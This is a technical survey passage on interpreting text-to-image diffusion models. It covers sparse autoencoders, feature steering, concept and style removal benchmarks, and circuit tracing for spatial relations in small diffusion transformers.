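"Knowledge" in a text-to-image model includes at least which person or style a phrase refers to and what that person or style looks like. A successful edit to the text encoder is reasonable evidence about where the model stores the first kind but poor evidence about the second, because a model that no longer connects "Van Gogh" with his brushwork may still contain everything needed to generate it.

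The failed edits in the other 11 blocks are further evidence for the first layer, but only for this type of edit. By the second block, attention has already copied information from the subject to the tokens after it, so changing the output at a single token may come too late. An edit that changed all the tokens might work in a later block. In DeepFloyd, LocoGen found controlling layers but the edit still failed, so whether an edit works depends on its form as well as its location.

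Redundancy weakens the inference further. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that transformers can represent the same information in many components. Researchers have also found that concepts removed from a diffusion model can be recovered, so an edit that stops a concept from appearing may leave the model's knowledge of it in place.

A fairer test of a location would compare editing it with making equally large edits to the same number of other layers, as Chen and colleagues partly did with their random layers. Zarei and colleagues removed artists' styles from PixArt-α by fine-tuning only the five highest-scoring blocks. This worked about as well as tuning all 28 blocks and did less damage to other content. But training fewer weights tends to preserve more of a model whichever weights are chosen, so they would have needed to tune five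 other blocks to show how much the choice mattered. Either way, tuning only five blocks made training 15–20% faster and used about 30% less memory.

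## Splitting diffusion activations into sparse features

The neurons that respond to an artist's name in Stable Diffusion probably contribute to other attributes too. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. This is possible if each feature is a direction in activation space, spread over many neurons.

Imagine a layer with three units and four features, whose directions are:

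| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Brick | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Water | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Snow | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Unit 1 is high for both fur and brick, so the pictures that activate it most show two unrelated things. Four directions can't all be perpendicular in three dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. This does little harm while only one or two are active at a time. If all four were active with equal strength, they would add up to (0, 0, 0), and later layers couldn't detect any of them.

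### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to recover such directions from a large number of recorded activations, without labels. For an activation $a$, it computes

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b)+b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat a = b + W_{\text{dec}}f, \qquad L = \|a-\hat a\|^2.$$

The encoder gives every feature in the dictionary a strength, and ReLU replaces negative strengths with zero. TopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the others to zero, so the researcher can set the number of active features directly. The decoder then multiplies each remaining strength by that feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. Older SAEs add a penalty on the total strength to the loss instead of using TopK, so the researcher has to find a penalty that gives the desired sparsity.

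Suppose the dictionary already holds the four directions in the table. Each row of the encoder is one third of the matching direction, all biases are zero and $k = 2$. A patch contains fur with strength 6 and brick with strength 3, so its activation is

$$6\,(1,1,1) + 3\,(1,-1,-1) = (9,3,3).$$

The encoder's scores are 5 for fur, 1 for brick, and −3 for both water and snow. TopK keeps fur and brick, and the decoder outputs 5(1, 1, 1) + 1(1, −1, −1) = (6, 4, 4). These are the right two features, but both strengths are too low, and the squared error is 9 + 1 + 1 = 11. Raising every encoder bias to 1.5 changes the strengths to 6.5 and 2.5 and the output to (9, 4, 4), which cuts the error to 2. Water and snow still score below zero, so they stay off. Training makes many small corrections like this one to both the directions and the biases.

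The loss measures only reconstruction error, so training can succeed without finding directions that mean anything to a person. Training can also leave much of the dictionary unused, because an item that never reaches the top $k$ gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss and can't improve. Researchers call these items dead features and often add an auxiliary loss to revive them.

### Four blocks of SDXL Turbo

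In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only one to four denoising steps. They chose the four of the U-Net's 11 cross-attention transformer blocks that affected the picture most: one in the shrinking half (down.2.1), one at the bottleneck (mid.0) and two in the expanding half (up.0.0 and up.0.1).

Each SAE decomposes the update its block adds to the residual stream, not the running total, so its features describe what that block contributes. The training data came from pictures generated in one step from 1.5 million captions. With 16×16 positions per picture, that gave 384 million vectors for each block. The best SAEs had 5,120 features, four times the number of channels, with 160 features active at each position.

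Surkov and colleagues built a tool for painting a feature onto part of a picture while the model generates it. Their experiments suggested that the blocks specialise, with one handling composition, another detail and another style. To measure this, they built RIEBench, a benchmark that moves features between two runs that start from the same noise. In one example, the prompts are identical except that one says "pig" and the other "bunny". A segmentation network marks the animal in each picture, and the program subtracts some of the bunny's features and adds some of the pig's inside the marked area. The benchmark scores the result by its CLIP similarity to the pig prompt and its LPIPS distance from the bunny picture.

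Features from the detail block worked best for adding, deleting or changing objects, and those from the style block worked best for colour, background and style. SAE features also allowed finer control than single neurons or whole activations over what moved from one picture to the other. The benchmark consists of favourable cases, though. Surkov and colleagues checked 50 examples for each of nine kinds of edit and kept only the 296 of 450 in which both pictures showed what they should and the segmentation was correct.

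The features still explained much of the variance in the activations when SDXL Turbo ran for four steps, and even when the original Stable Diffusion XL ran for 20, although the SAEs had not been trained for either setting. After the early steps, the set of active features changed little from one step to the next.

When steering the original model with classifier-free guidance, Surkov and colleagues found that adding a feature in both passes inhibited its effect, so they added it in the pass with the prompt and subtracted it in the empty-prompt pass. If the feature shifts the prediction by $\delta$ in the prompted pass and $-\delta$ in the empty-prompt pass, the guided prediction shifts by $s\delta - (1-s)\delta = (2s-1)\delta$, where $s$ is the guidance scale. At a scale of 5 this is $9\delta$, compared with $\delta$ when both passes shift by $\delta$.

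### Dead features in Flux

A diffusion transformer was harder to decompose. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) studied the residual stream of FLUX.1 Schnell, a 12-billion-parameter MM-DiT, focusing on the image tokens at a layer about halfway through the model. At first, more than 99% of the SAE features were dead, with or without an auxiliary loss. This was hard to detect from reconstruction quality, because SAEs with fewer than 1,000 live features could still explain over 60% of the variance.

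This happened because most of the variance in Flux's residual stream lies along a few dozen principal components. If one direction has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 1, an SAE that doesn't reconstruct the second loses only about 1% of the total variance, so learning features for that direction would barely reduce the training loss.

Shabalin and colleagues therefore whitened the activations before training. They rotated the activations onto their principal components, then subtracted each component's mean and divided by its standard deviation, so that every component counted equally. After this, fewer than 30% of the features were dead. Dividing each original coordinate by its standard deviation, without the rotation, worked about as well. That fits their finding that the directions with the most variance lined up with individual coordinates, which puzzled them.

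Steering with a live feature often had the effect its strongest examples suggested, but only if the prompt already suited the feature. For example, a feature for anime style changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Subtracting a feature sometimes worked too, but could remove only small details. Shabalin and colleagues suggest that a feature in a later layer has little effect unless it relates to what earlier layers have already added to the image representation.

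A simpler reason may be that the SAEs were trained only on activations from pure noise but were used to steer the first five of seven steps, and the input is no longer pure noise after the first step. Steering at all seven steps introduced noticeable artifacts. Surkov and colleagues' features did transfer across steps, but in a different architecture.

### Taking the denoising step into account

Activations change in size and content as a diffusion model generates an image, and a single SAE dictionary has to represent them all. To avoid this problem, Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each stage, but then the features in one dictionary aren't linked to those in the next.

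*TIDE* keeps one dictionary per layer and adjusts the activations to the step before encoding them:

$$a_{\text{mod}} = a\,(1+\text{scale}_t) + \text{shift}_t.$$

The scale and shift depend on the step number $t$ and start from the values the transformer's own normalisation layers use. If a feature's activation triples late in the run only because all activations have grown, a suitable scale can undo the growth, so the encoder can treat early and late steps alike. The table compares TIDE with a plain SAE on validation data, averaged over the 28 layers of PixArt-α. "Sampled" means training used only a random sixteenth of each picture's tokens.

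| Method | Mean squared error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE | 0.0123 | 0.935 |
| Plain SAE, sampled | 0.0126 | 0.962 |
| TIDE | 0.0102 | 0.944 |
| TIDE, sampled | 0.0102 | 0.964 |

The adjustment lowered the error by 17–19% and made training converge faster. Most of the improvement in cosine similarity came from the sampling, which is unrelated to time. It's also unclear how easy the resulting features are to interpret. The stated sparsity is 5%. If this means that 5% of the 73,728 features are active at each position, that is about 3,700, compared with 160 in SDXL Turbo.

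A better reconstruction doesn't show when a feature enters the picture. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, tackled this by training one SAE on whole runs. They recorded a cross-attention layer's updates at the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points of a 50-step run. Much of each activation can be predicted from the previous one, so they fitted a linear model for every position and kept only what it missed:

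$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + c_i).$$

The SAE's input is one long vector containing the first activation and the five residuals that follow. Suppose a feature appears at the third point with strength 1, and the linear model predicts that 90% of it survives each transition. The raw activations are then 0, 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, while the residuals are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0. A dictionary item must cover four points to represent the raw sequence, but only the point where the feature appeared to represent the residuals. Applying the linear model step by step to the item's direction then recovers how the feature evolves over the whole sequence.

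This dictionary explained 47% of the variance in the raw activations, compared with 58% for a dictionary trained on them directly. It did better on the residuals, explaining 31% against 18%. By one measure, 64% of its features acted mainly at a single transition, compared with 4% for the raw-activation dictionary. But that measure uses the same linear model as the training. When the measure used plain differences between neighbouring points instead, the figures were 59% and 37%, so the advantage remained but was much smaller.

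Yeung and colleagues ran a more practical test of whether the features reveal when something changed. For 290 pairs of prompts from RIEBench, they switched from one prompt to the other at one of four points, then trained a linear classifier to identify that point from the resulting change in feature strengths. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Dictionary | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, five best features |
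|---|---|---|
| Residuals, whole run | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Raw activations, whole run | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Raw activations, one dictionary shared by all points | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Residuals, separate dictionary for each point | 0.63 | 0.42 |

Separate dictionaries for each point in the diffusion run work best when the classifier uses all the features, because each feature belongs to one point and its activity indicates the time. However, they can't be used to track a feature through the run, and their advantage nearly disappears when the classifier uses only five features.

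An early switch also changes the picture more than a late one, so the size of the change can reveal when the switch happened. When Yeung and colleagues removed this clue by scaling all changes to the same length, accuracy for the whole-run residual dictionary rose to 0.54, while accuracy for the raw one fell to 0.27, close to chance. On a class-conditional DiT, where they switched the class label instead of the prompt, five features gave an accuracy of 0.62, against 0.54 for a dictionary built like TIDE's. The two were level once the changes were scaled to the same length.

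These results all come from one layer in each model. Yeung and colleagues do not determine what the features mean or what causal role they play.

### Giving a feature a meaning

Training produces numbered features, and someone has to work out what each one represents. People usually start by collecting the image patches where a feature is strongest and looking for what they have in common. With tens of thousands of features, they can't do this for every one.

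Shabalin and colleagues used a vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to describe features and score the descriptions automatically. The model receives the pictures that activate a feature most strongly, with the active areas tinted blue. It describes what is highlighted in each picture, then writes one description of the common pattern. In a separate call, it receives one tinted picture and the description, and rates how well they match from 0 to 1. The researchers instruct it to be very critical and to give vague descriptions low scores.

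With a dictionary of 64,000 features, SAE features generally scored higher than the neurons in Flux's feed-forward layers, although a few neurons scored extremely well. The comparison also included ITDA, which builds its dictionary from recorded activations, adding an activation whenever the current dictionary reconstructs it badly. ITDA scored about as high as the SAE, but its features mostly stood for colours, textures and regions, while the SAE's more often stood for objects such as hats and faces. A high score therefore means that a feature is easy to describe, not that it is useful for controlling the picture.

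The strongest examples can also be unrepresentative. The GAN unit that seemed to mark sofas, for example, mostly highlighted ceilings in a larger sample. Shabalin and colleagues also raise the concern that their pipeline might pick up on simple properties such as colour.

Another approach is to create an image that activates the feature. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, call their version latent visualization by optimization. It shows what activates a feature, which can differ from the effect on the output that steering shows. For example, a feature might activate on snow, but adding it during steering might only brighten the image.

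Their program first finds up to three denoising steps at which the feature is most often among the 20 strongest. It generates a starting picture by steering with the feature, then adjusts the picture's latent 100 times by gradient ascent to make the feature more active at the chosen step. A penalty discourages latent values outside −3 to 3, because such values were rare in the decoder's training. The program can also mix in fresh noise at each adjustment, at the level the U-Net was trained to handle at that step, but this improved the results for some features and worsened them for others.

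Szokalski and Modrzejewski applied this to one attention layer of a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. For one SAE feature, the top dataset examples had no object or texture in common. The optimised pictures consistently showed strokes running from top left to bottom right, and the dataset examples shared that diagonal composition. Other features produced human figures, roses, cables and waterfall foam. Pictures for the layer's raw channels were much less coherent, and one mixed eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur.

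That channel's top examples were all animals, so it may represent the single concept "animal", which makes it weaker evidence of superposition than it may seem. Szokalski and Modrzejewski also tuned the settings by eye, which leaves room for wishful thinking. Feature 14, for example, looked like a muddy texture until they increased the regularisation, and then it looked like cables. They didn't measure how clear the pictures were because there is no accepted metric for it.

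The optimisation had to start from a steered picture, because starting from random noise produced only noise. Some of what appears in the result could therefore come from the starting picture. This is unlikely for the diagonal feature, whose steered pictures showed no consistent diagonal. However, its optimised pictures activated the feature at strengths of 7 to 10.6, while ordinary pictures reached at most 3 to 4, so the optimised pictures may exaggerate whatever the feature normally responds to.

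### Would random directions do as well?

A feature can have a convincing label and still be an artifact of the method that found it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using artificial data and language models.

The artificial activations had 100 coordinates and contained 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the TopK type recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

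For the language-model tests, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with either the dictionary directions or the encoder frozen at their random starting values. In a milder version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. The table shows results for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept, such as a text's language. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

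| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions frozen at random values | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen at random values | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated labels for the features of the near-random version scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests don't guarantee that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of SAEs, and they didn't test transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input.

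No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. Frozen directions come close in probing but fall well behind in editing, where the near-random version does best. That version still leaves training some room to align directions with real features. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training could use this component to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

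Still, the free component can't fully explain the editing score. Raising the required cosine to 0.95 shrinks that component to 0.31, but the score fell only to 0.68.

Chanin's audit of the benchmarks, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), helps to interpret this study. He ran each benchmark five times on the same SAE for the same layer of Gemma, changing only the random seed. For probing with a single feature, two scores had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between full training and frozen directions is about 0.03, so a single run couldn't tell them apart. For the editing score, the threshold was only 0.004, far below the gap of 0.17 between those two versions.

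On artificial data with known features, Chanin found that probing scores tended to rise with the quality of the SAE, so the test has some value. A version with 113 datasets instead of five was much less noisy. However, Chanin also cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that two training runs of the same SAE with different seeds share only about 30% of their features. One would expect more overlap if a dictionary were an inventory of what the network contains.

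Korznikov and colleagues ran a small visual comparison of trained and randomly initialised SAEs on CLIP's image encoder. In two of the four layers, some trained features showed clearer concepts. In the other two, many were ambiguous, and the difference from random features wasn't always clear. CLIP isn't a generator, so the result applies to diffusion models only by analogy.

For image generators, Surkov and colleagues, Shabalin and colleagues, and Szokalski and Modrzejewski all compared their features with neurons or raw channels. Frozen random directions would be a stricter baseline, and they might do surprisingly well on automated labelling. Neighbouring positions in an image have similar activations, as Shabalin and colleagues point out, so a random direction would tend to be active over connected regions, which a vision-language model could often name.

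RIEBench could provide a causal version of the test. Moving all 160 of a patch's active features largely copies the patch's activation, which any dictionary that reconstructs well can do, whatever its directions mean. If trained features are better than random ones, moving only a few of them should show the difference.

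## Changing and removing content with sparse features

Researchers can add content to an image by adding a sparse feature's decoder direction to the activations at chosen positions and denoising steps. To remove content, they encode the activations with the sparse autoencoder (SAE), lower the feature's strength, and add the resulting change in the SAE's output to the original activations.

Adding only the difference between the edited and original reconstructions to the activation preserves what the SAE failed to reconstruct. In the toy dictionary of fur, brick, water and snow, the activation (9, 3, 3) contained fur with strength 6 and brick with strength 3, but the encoder estimated 5 and 1. Setting the fur strength to zero subtracts 5(1, 1, 1) and leaves (4, −2, −2). Some fur remains because the encoder underestimated its strength by 1; brick alone would be (3, −3, −3). Setting the strength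 to −1 instead of 0 removes the rest, which is one reason to push a feature below zero. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, (1, −1, −1), would have removed all the fur but also two thirds of the brick.

Adding a feature's direction too strongly damages the picture. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure strength relative to the typical length of an activation vector. If the added direction is perpendicular to an activation of that length, a strength of 0.15 rotates the activation by 9 degrees, 0.3 by 17 degrees and 1.5 by 56 degrees. The more the activation rotates, the less it resembles those that later layers received in training. When they used one feature to make a dress red, raising the strength from 0.15 to 0.3 nearly doubled the change to the rest of the picture without improving the match with "red dress".

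### One feature per style

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) removed styles and objects from a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that the makers of the UnlearnCanvas benchmark had fine-tuned on its 50 styles and 20 objects. Using activations from all 50 denoising steps, Cywiński and Deja trained one SAE on the cross-attention block whose ablation most affected style and another on the block whose ablation most affected objects. Each SAE has 20,480 features, with 32 active per position.

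To find the features for a concept $c$, the method compares their shares of the total activation:

$$\mathrm{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(c)} - \frac{\mu_i(\neg c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\neg c)}.$$

Here $\mu_i(c)$ is the average strength of feature $i$ in pictures with the concept, and $\mu_i(\neg c)$ is its average strength in pictures without it, at the same denoising step. A feature that supplies 4% of the activation in cartoons and 0.5% elsewhere scores 0.035. A feature that supplies 6% in both scores zero, even though it is stronger in cartoons than the first feature. The method uses only the top feature at each step for a style, and 1.9 features on average for an object.

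Wherever a selected feature's strength exceeds its overall average, the method multiplies that strength by $\gamma\,\mu_i(c)$, where $\gamma$ is negative. If $\gamma = -1$ and $\mu_i(c) = 2$, a strength of 3 becomes −6, which is well below the zero that would switch the feature off. A $\gamma$ of −1 worked for every style, but objects needed separate tuning, with values from −1 for jellyfish to −30 for cats.

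The table compares SAeUron with three methods that fine-tune the model, as scored by the benchmark's classifiers. "Removed" is the percentage of pictures in which the classifier no longer detects the target. The other columns give the percentage of correct classifications for content that should stay.

| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
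|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| EDiff | 92.4 | 73.9 | 98.9 | 86.7 | 94.0 | 48.5 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| SAeUron | 96.8 | 98.7 | 98.1 | 84.2 | 90.1 | 76.8 |

For styles, SAeUron had the best average of the ten methods in the full comparison, at 97.9% compared with 91.2% for ESD. For objects, it came second, at 83.7% compared with 94.3% for SalUn. Removing an object often also damaged the picture's style, possibly because objects needed large multipliers.

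When Cywiński and Deja added the selected style features to runs with an empty prompt, the pictures also took on those styles. But the SAEs had learned from prompts that named every style in the test. An SAE trained on only 25 of the styles removed those 25 in 99.8% of pictures and the other styles in 51.0%.

Cywiński and Deja also tested an attack that adds five prompt tokens, found by search, to bring the removed content back. It barely affected style removal but greatly reduced the score for object removal. They argue that the classifier must always pick an object label, so it may pick the removed object even when the picture contains none of the listed objects. The CLIP similarity between the picture and the removed object's name rose only from 0.233 to 0.240. A comparison in *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) found SAeUron less effective against this kind of attack than on ordinary prompts,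 but the paper cautions that such attacks transfer poorly between models. SAeUron leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so anyone who runs the model without the SAE can generate the removed content.

Xu and colleagues tried a similar rule on two newer diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, with SAEs trained on ordinary captions. They suppressed one feature for each of ten styles. Among the SAEs that kept at least 90% of other styles and objects, the best removed the target style in 53.8% of pictures from SANA-Sprint and 44.0% from Nitro. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they chose the SAEs using the same test data. When they suppressed the feature for a different style, the classifier failed to detect the target style in 3.5% and 1.2% of pictures, about its error rate without any intervention.

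One SAE for SANA-Sprint reached 89.0% on style removal, but suppressing the wrong feature also "removed" the style in 49.5% of pictures, so much of the apparent success was general damage to the pictures.

### Changing the prompt's activations

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, applied an SAE to the text encoder instead of the denoiser. A user describes the concept in a phrase $C$, such as a list of words for nudity. The program encodes the phrase's activations $x_C$ with the SAE and adds the decoded result to the activations $x$ of the actual prompt:

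$$x' = x + \lambda\,W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x_C).$$

A negative $\lambda$ removes the concept and a positive one adds it. The method uses every feature that is active for the phrase, so there is no separate selection step.

The text encoder runs before denoising, so the edit adds little time (3.16 seconds per picture instead of 3.02). Generators that share a text encoder can also share the SAE. However, the edit can't target one part of the picture, and it can't directly suppress content that the denoiser adds without being prompted. Strong edits sometimes changed the identity of objects. For example, steering a scene towards winter also changed the style of a bench.

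The main test used Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the percentage of pictures a nudity detector flagged, first for I2P, a set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, and then averaged over four sets of adversarial prompts.

| Method | I2P | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 17.80 | 87.05 |
| Negative prompt | 0.74 | 26.98 |
| TraSCE (negative prompt plus gradients) | 0.45 | 5.75 |
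| Concept Steerers | 0.36 | 4.28 |
| MACE (changes the weights) | 1.51 | 1.68 |

A negative prompt replaces the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance with words for the unwanted content. On I2P, this did almost as well as the SAE, which had been trained on the same I2P prompts. The SAE's advantage was much larger on the adversarial prompts. Kim and Ghadiyaram claim the best average robustness for the SAE, but MACE's adversarial average was lower. However, MACE followed harmless prompts less closely, with a CLIP score of 28.7 compared with 30.8.

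It's unclear how much the sparse dictionary contributes. If the SAE reconstructed $x_C$ perfectly, $W_{\text{dec}}f(x_C)$ would equal $x_C$ minus a constant vector, and the program could add $\lambda$ times that difference without training an SAE. The comparison doesn't include this simpler edit.

### Finding a feature from a text query

SAeUron selects features with labelled pictures, and RIEBench needs the activations of a target picture, whereas D-Scope needs only a text query. Xu and colleagues trained 150 SAEs, one for each combination of two one-step transformers (SANA-Sprint and Nitro), five layers, three types of SAE and five ways of scaling the activations or initialising the SAE's bias. Each SAE has 18,432 features.

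To index a feature, the program finds where the feature is strongest in each of 10,000 generated pictures, and keeps the patches from the 64 pictures with the highest strengths. It leaves out features active in fewer than 64 pictures. SigLIP 2, a pair of image and text encoders similar to CLIP, turns each patch into a vector, and the average of these vectors, weighted by strength, represents the feature. The program then selects the feature whose vector is closest in angle to the query's.

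With the query "red dress", this direct search may find a feature for dresses. The contrastive version first subtracts the vector for "dress". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "dress" is (1, 0), "red dress" is (0.9, 0.44), and the dictionary has a dress feature at (1, 0) and a red feature at (0, 1). The direct search gives the dress feature a similarity of 0.9 and the red feature 0.44. After subtraction and rescaling to length 1, the query is (−0.22, 0.98), which is more similar to the red feature.

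The benchmark tests 100 changes, such as making a chair metal or opening an umbrella, in ten contexts each, for a total of 1,000 cases. Half of the original prompts don't specify the property to be changed, and half specify a conflicting one. A segmentation network outlines the object, and the program adds the feature's direction only inside the outline, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same. The target gain is the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the query and a crop around the object. LPIPS measures the change to the rest of the picture.

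For comparison, Xu and colleagues computed a dense direction for each case. They generated a second picture from a prompt that included the change, averaged the activations over the object's region in both runs, and subtracted one average from the other. They also tested the new prompt on its own.

The table shows results for one type of dictionary at a middle layer, with all values multiplied by 1,000. SANA-Sprint was distilled from SANA, a slower, multi-step model, and the SANA results use SANA-Sprint's dictionaries.

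| Method | SANA-Sprint: gain | SANA-Sprint: change outside | Nitro: gain | Nitro: change outside | SANA: gain | SANA: change outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | 37.9 | 392.8 | 36.4 | 289.6 | 39.3 | 421.1 |
| Dense direction | 38.8 | 147.4 | 29.0 | 59.5 | 34.8 | 219.2 |
| Sparse feature, direct | 26.2 | 164.3 | 21.5 | 55.8 | 23.1 | 224.4 |
| Sparse feature, contrastive | 33.4 | 165.6 | 21.7 | 52.0 | 30.0 | 242.0 |

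The best dictionaries reached 86% of the dense direction's gain on SANA-Sprint and SANA, and 78% on Nitro. The averages over each model's 15 middle-layer dictionaries were 79% for SANA-Sprint, 82% for SANA and 69% for Nitro. Contrastive search gave a higher gain than direct search in all 45 comparisons, but it didn't consistently protect the rest of the picture. Colours and patterns were easier to change than an object's state or shape.

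These gains depend on choosing the strength afterwards. Xu and colleagues ran every case at ten strengths and reported the one with the highest gain. Suppose a useless direction changed the score at random, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 in the table's units, independently at each strength. The best of the ten would still average about 15. The dense direction had the same advantage, but choosing the best strength could still inflate the ratio between the two gains. If luck added 10 to both gains on SANA-Sprint, the underlying ratio would be 81% instead of 86%. Xu and colleagues also used SigLIP 2 to select the feature, choose the strength and grade the result. They didn't include random directions in the comparison, which would show how much of the gain comes from choosing the right feature.

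As in Flux, good reconstruction didn't guarantee many usable features. One dictionary for an early layer of Nitro explained 99.97% of the variance, but only 1.5% of its features had been active in the last stretch of training. For two of the three SAE types, initialising the SAE's bias at the mean or median activation gave 1.8 to 4.4 times as many searchable features and improved the gain in 22 of 24 comparisons. The third type, TopK, already had more than 12,000 searchable features, and adding more didn't consistently help.

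### Responding to a concept and producing it

The patches in D-Scope's index show what activates a feature, but a feature can detect a concept well without being a good way to produce or remove it.

In the style experiment, suppressing the feature selected for mosaics in SANA-Sprint removed the style from all 40 test pictures. The feature for neon lines was selected by the same rule, but suppressing it removed the style from only one picture in 40. In Nitro, suppressing the neon feature removed the style from 90% of pictures, and suppressing the mosaic feature removed it from 32.5%. SANA-Sprint's neon feature may merely accompany the style, like the unit that produced shade under the trees, or other features may produce the style without it.

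Detecting content well is also easier than it may seem. Cywiński and Deja found that even randomly chosen SAE features identified objects much better than guessing. Xu and colleagues found a feature in SANA-Sprint that distinguished nude pictures from others with an AUROC of 0.98, meaning that a random nude picture scored higher than a random other picture 98% of the time. The feature is a promising detector, but the experiment didn't test whether suppressing it would stop the model from generating nudity.

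Researchers first examined this gap in language models. According to Xu and colleagues, Arad and colleagues (2025) distinguished features that respond to a concept in the input from features that affect the output, and steered models better by selecting features for their effect on the output. For image generators, one could shortlist features by their patches, test each on a few pictures, and keep those that make the intended change.

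An SAE can also be trained so that detecting and removing a concept involve the same features. *SAEmnesia* (2025) uses concept labels during training to tie each concept to one feature, because ordinary SAEs may split a concept over many. It reports a 9.22% improvement in removal over the best earlier SAE method. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) also trains with concept labels, but lets each concept use many features and separates the patterns they form. Both methods need a list of concepts beforehand, so they lose part of the appeal of an unsupervised dictionary.

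### Simpler baselines

The broadest comparison of SAE steering with simpler methods, the AxBench benchmark cited by Xu and colleagues, also used language models. Prompting and other simple baselines steered the models better than the SAE methods tested. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites evidence from language models that steering with SAE features degrades the output no matter which features one changes, and reports a similar limitation when removing concepts from diffusion models.

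In image generators, whether sparse features work better than other methods depends on the task and the baseline. SAeUron did better than fine-tuning at removing styles but not objects, and Concept Steerers clearly beat a negative prompt only on adversarial prompts. In D-Scope's tests, the dense direction had a higher average gain than every sparse dictionary. On SANA-Sprint and SANA, it also changed the rest of the picture less than the sparse features in the table did. The dense direction requires a second picture, which a one-step generator can make in a single pass. A sparse feature doesn't need one, and a person can look through its 64 patches before using it.

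## Tracing circuits through a diffusion transformer

A list of important parts doesn't show how they work together. Yamamoto and colleagues' ranking, for example, finds components that affect the colour of a door, but not which of them supplies information to which. A circuit includes these connections. Suppose that ablating head A puts an object in the wrong place, and ablating head B spoils its shape. The heads may work independently, or B may depend on A's output for the object's position. A researcher can distinguish these cases by giving B only A's output and checking whether B still functions correctly.

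### Two shapes and eight relations

In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan ran this kind of test on small DiTs they had trained from scratch. Each of the 10,000 training pictures showed two different shapes, one red and one blue, on a grey background. A typical caption was "red square is to the lower left of blue triangle". The captions covered eight spatial relations in varied wording and left out each colour half the time. The largest model had 12 layers, each with 12 cross-attention heads to read the prompt.

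In the first version, the text encoder gave each token a fixed random vector and added an encoding of its position in the sentence. These vectors contained no information about a word's meaning or its neighbours, so the DiT had to work out the relation itself. It needed word order to do this, because "red square above blue circle" and "blue circle above red square" contain the same words. The largest model got the relation right in 84% of pictures, but in only 21% without the position encoding.

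Each run has 14 denoising steps. Wang and colleagues searched more than 10 million attention maps with a method they call attention synopsis. A program finds the shapes in each finished picture and marks their image tokens, along with a category of prompt tokens, such as the relation words. For each head, it adds up the attention weights between the two groups at every step, then averages these sums over the steps. This gives one number per head, or a 12×12 table for the whole model.

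Head 8 of layer 2 stood out in the table for the first object and the relation words, and head 3 of layer 4 stood out in the table for objects and their own shape words. The second head linked "square" to the square whatever the relation was, and whether the word came first or second in the caption.

### How a position combines with a relation word

The relation head was active from the first step, when the picture was still pure noise. It could be, because its attention scores depend mainly on where an image token is rather than on what it shows. If $e_p$ encodes position $p$ on the image grid and $v_r$ is the vector of relation word $r$, the score is

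$$s(p,r) = (W_Q\,e_p)\cdot(W_K\,v_r),$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices. Wang and colleagues computed this score for every position and found smooth gradients. For "above", the score was highest at the top of the picture and fell towards the bottom.

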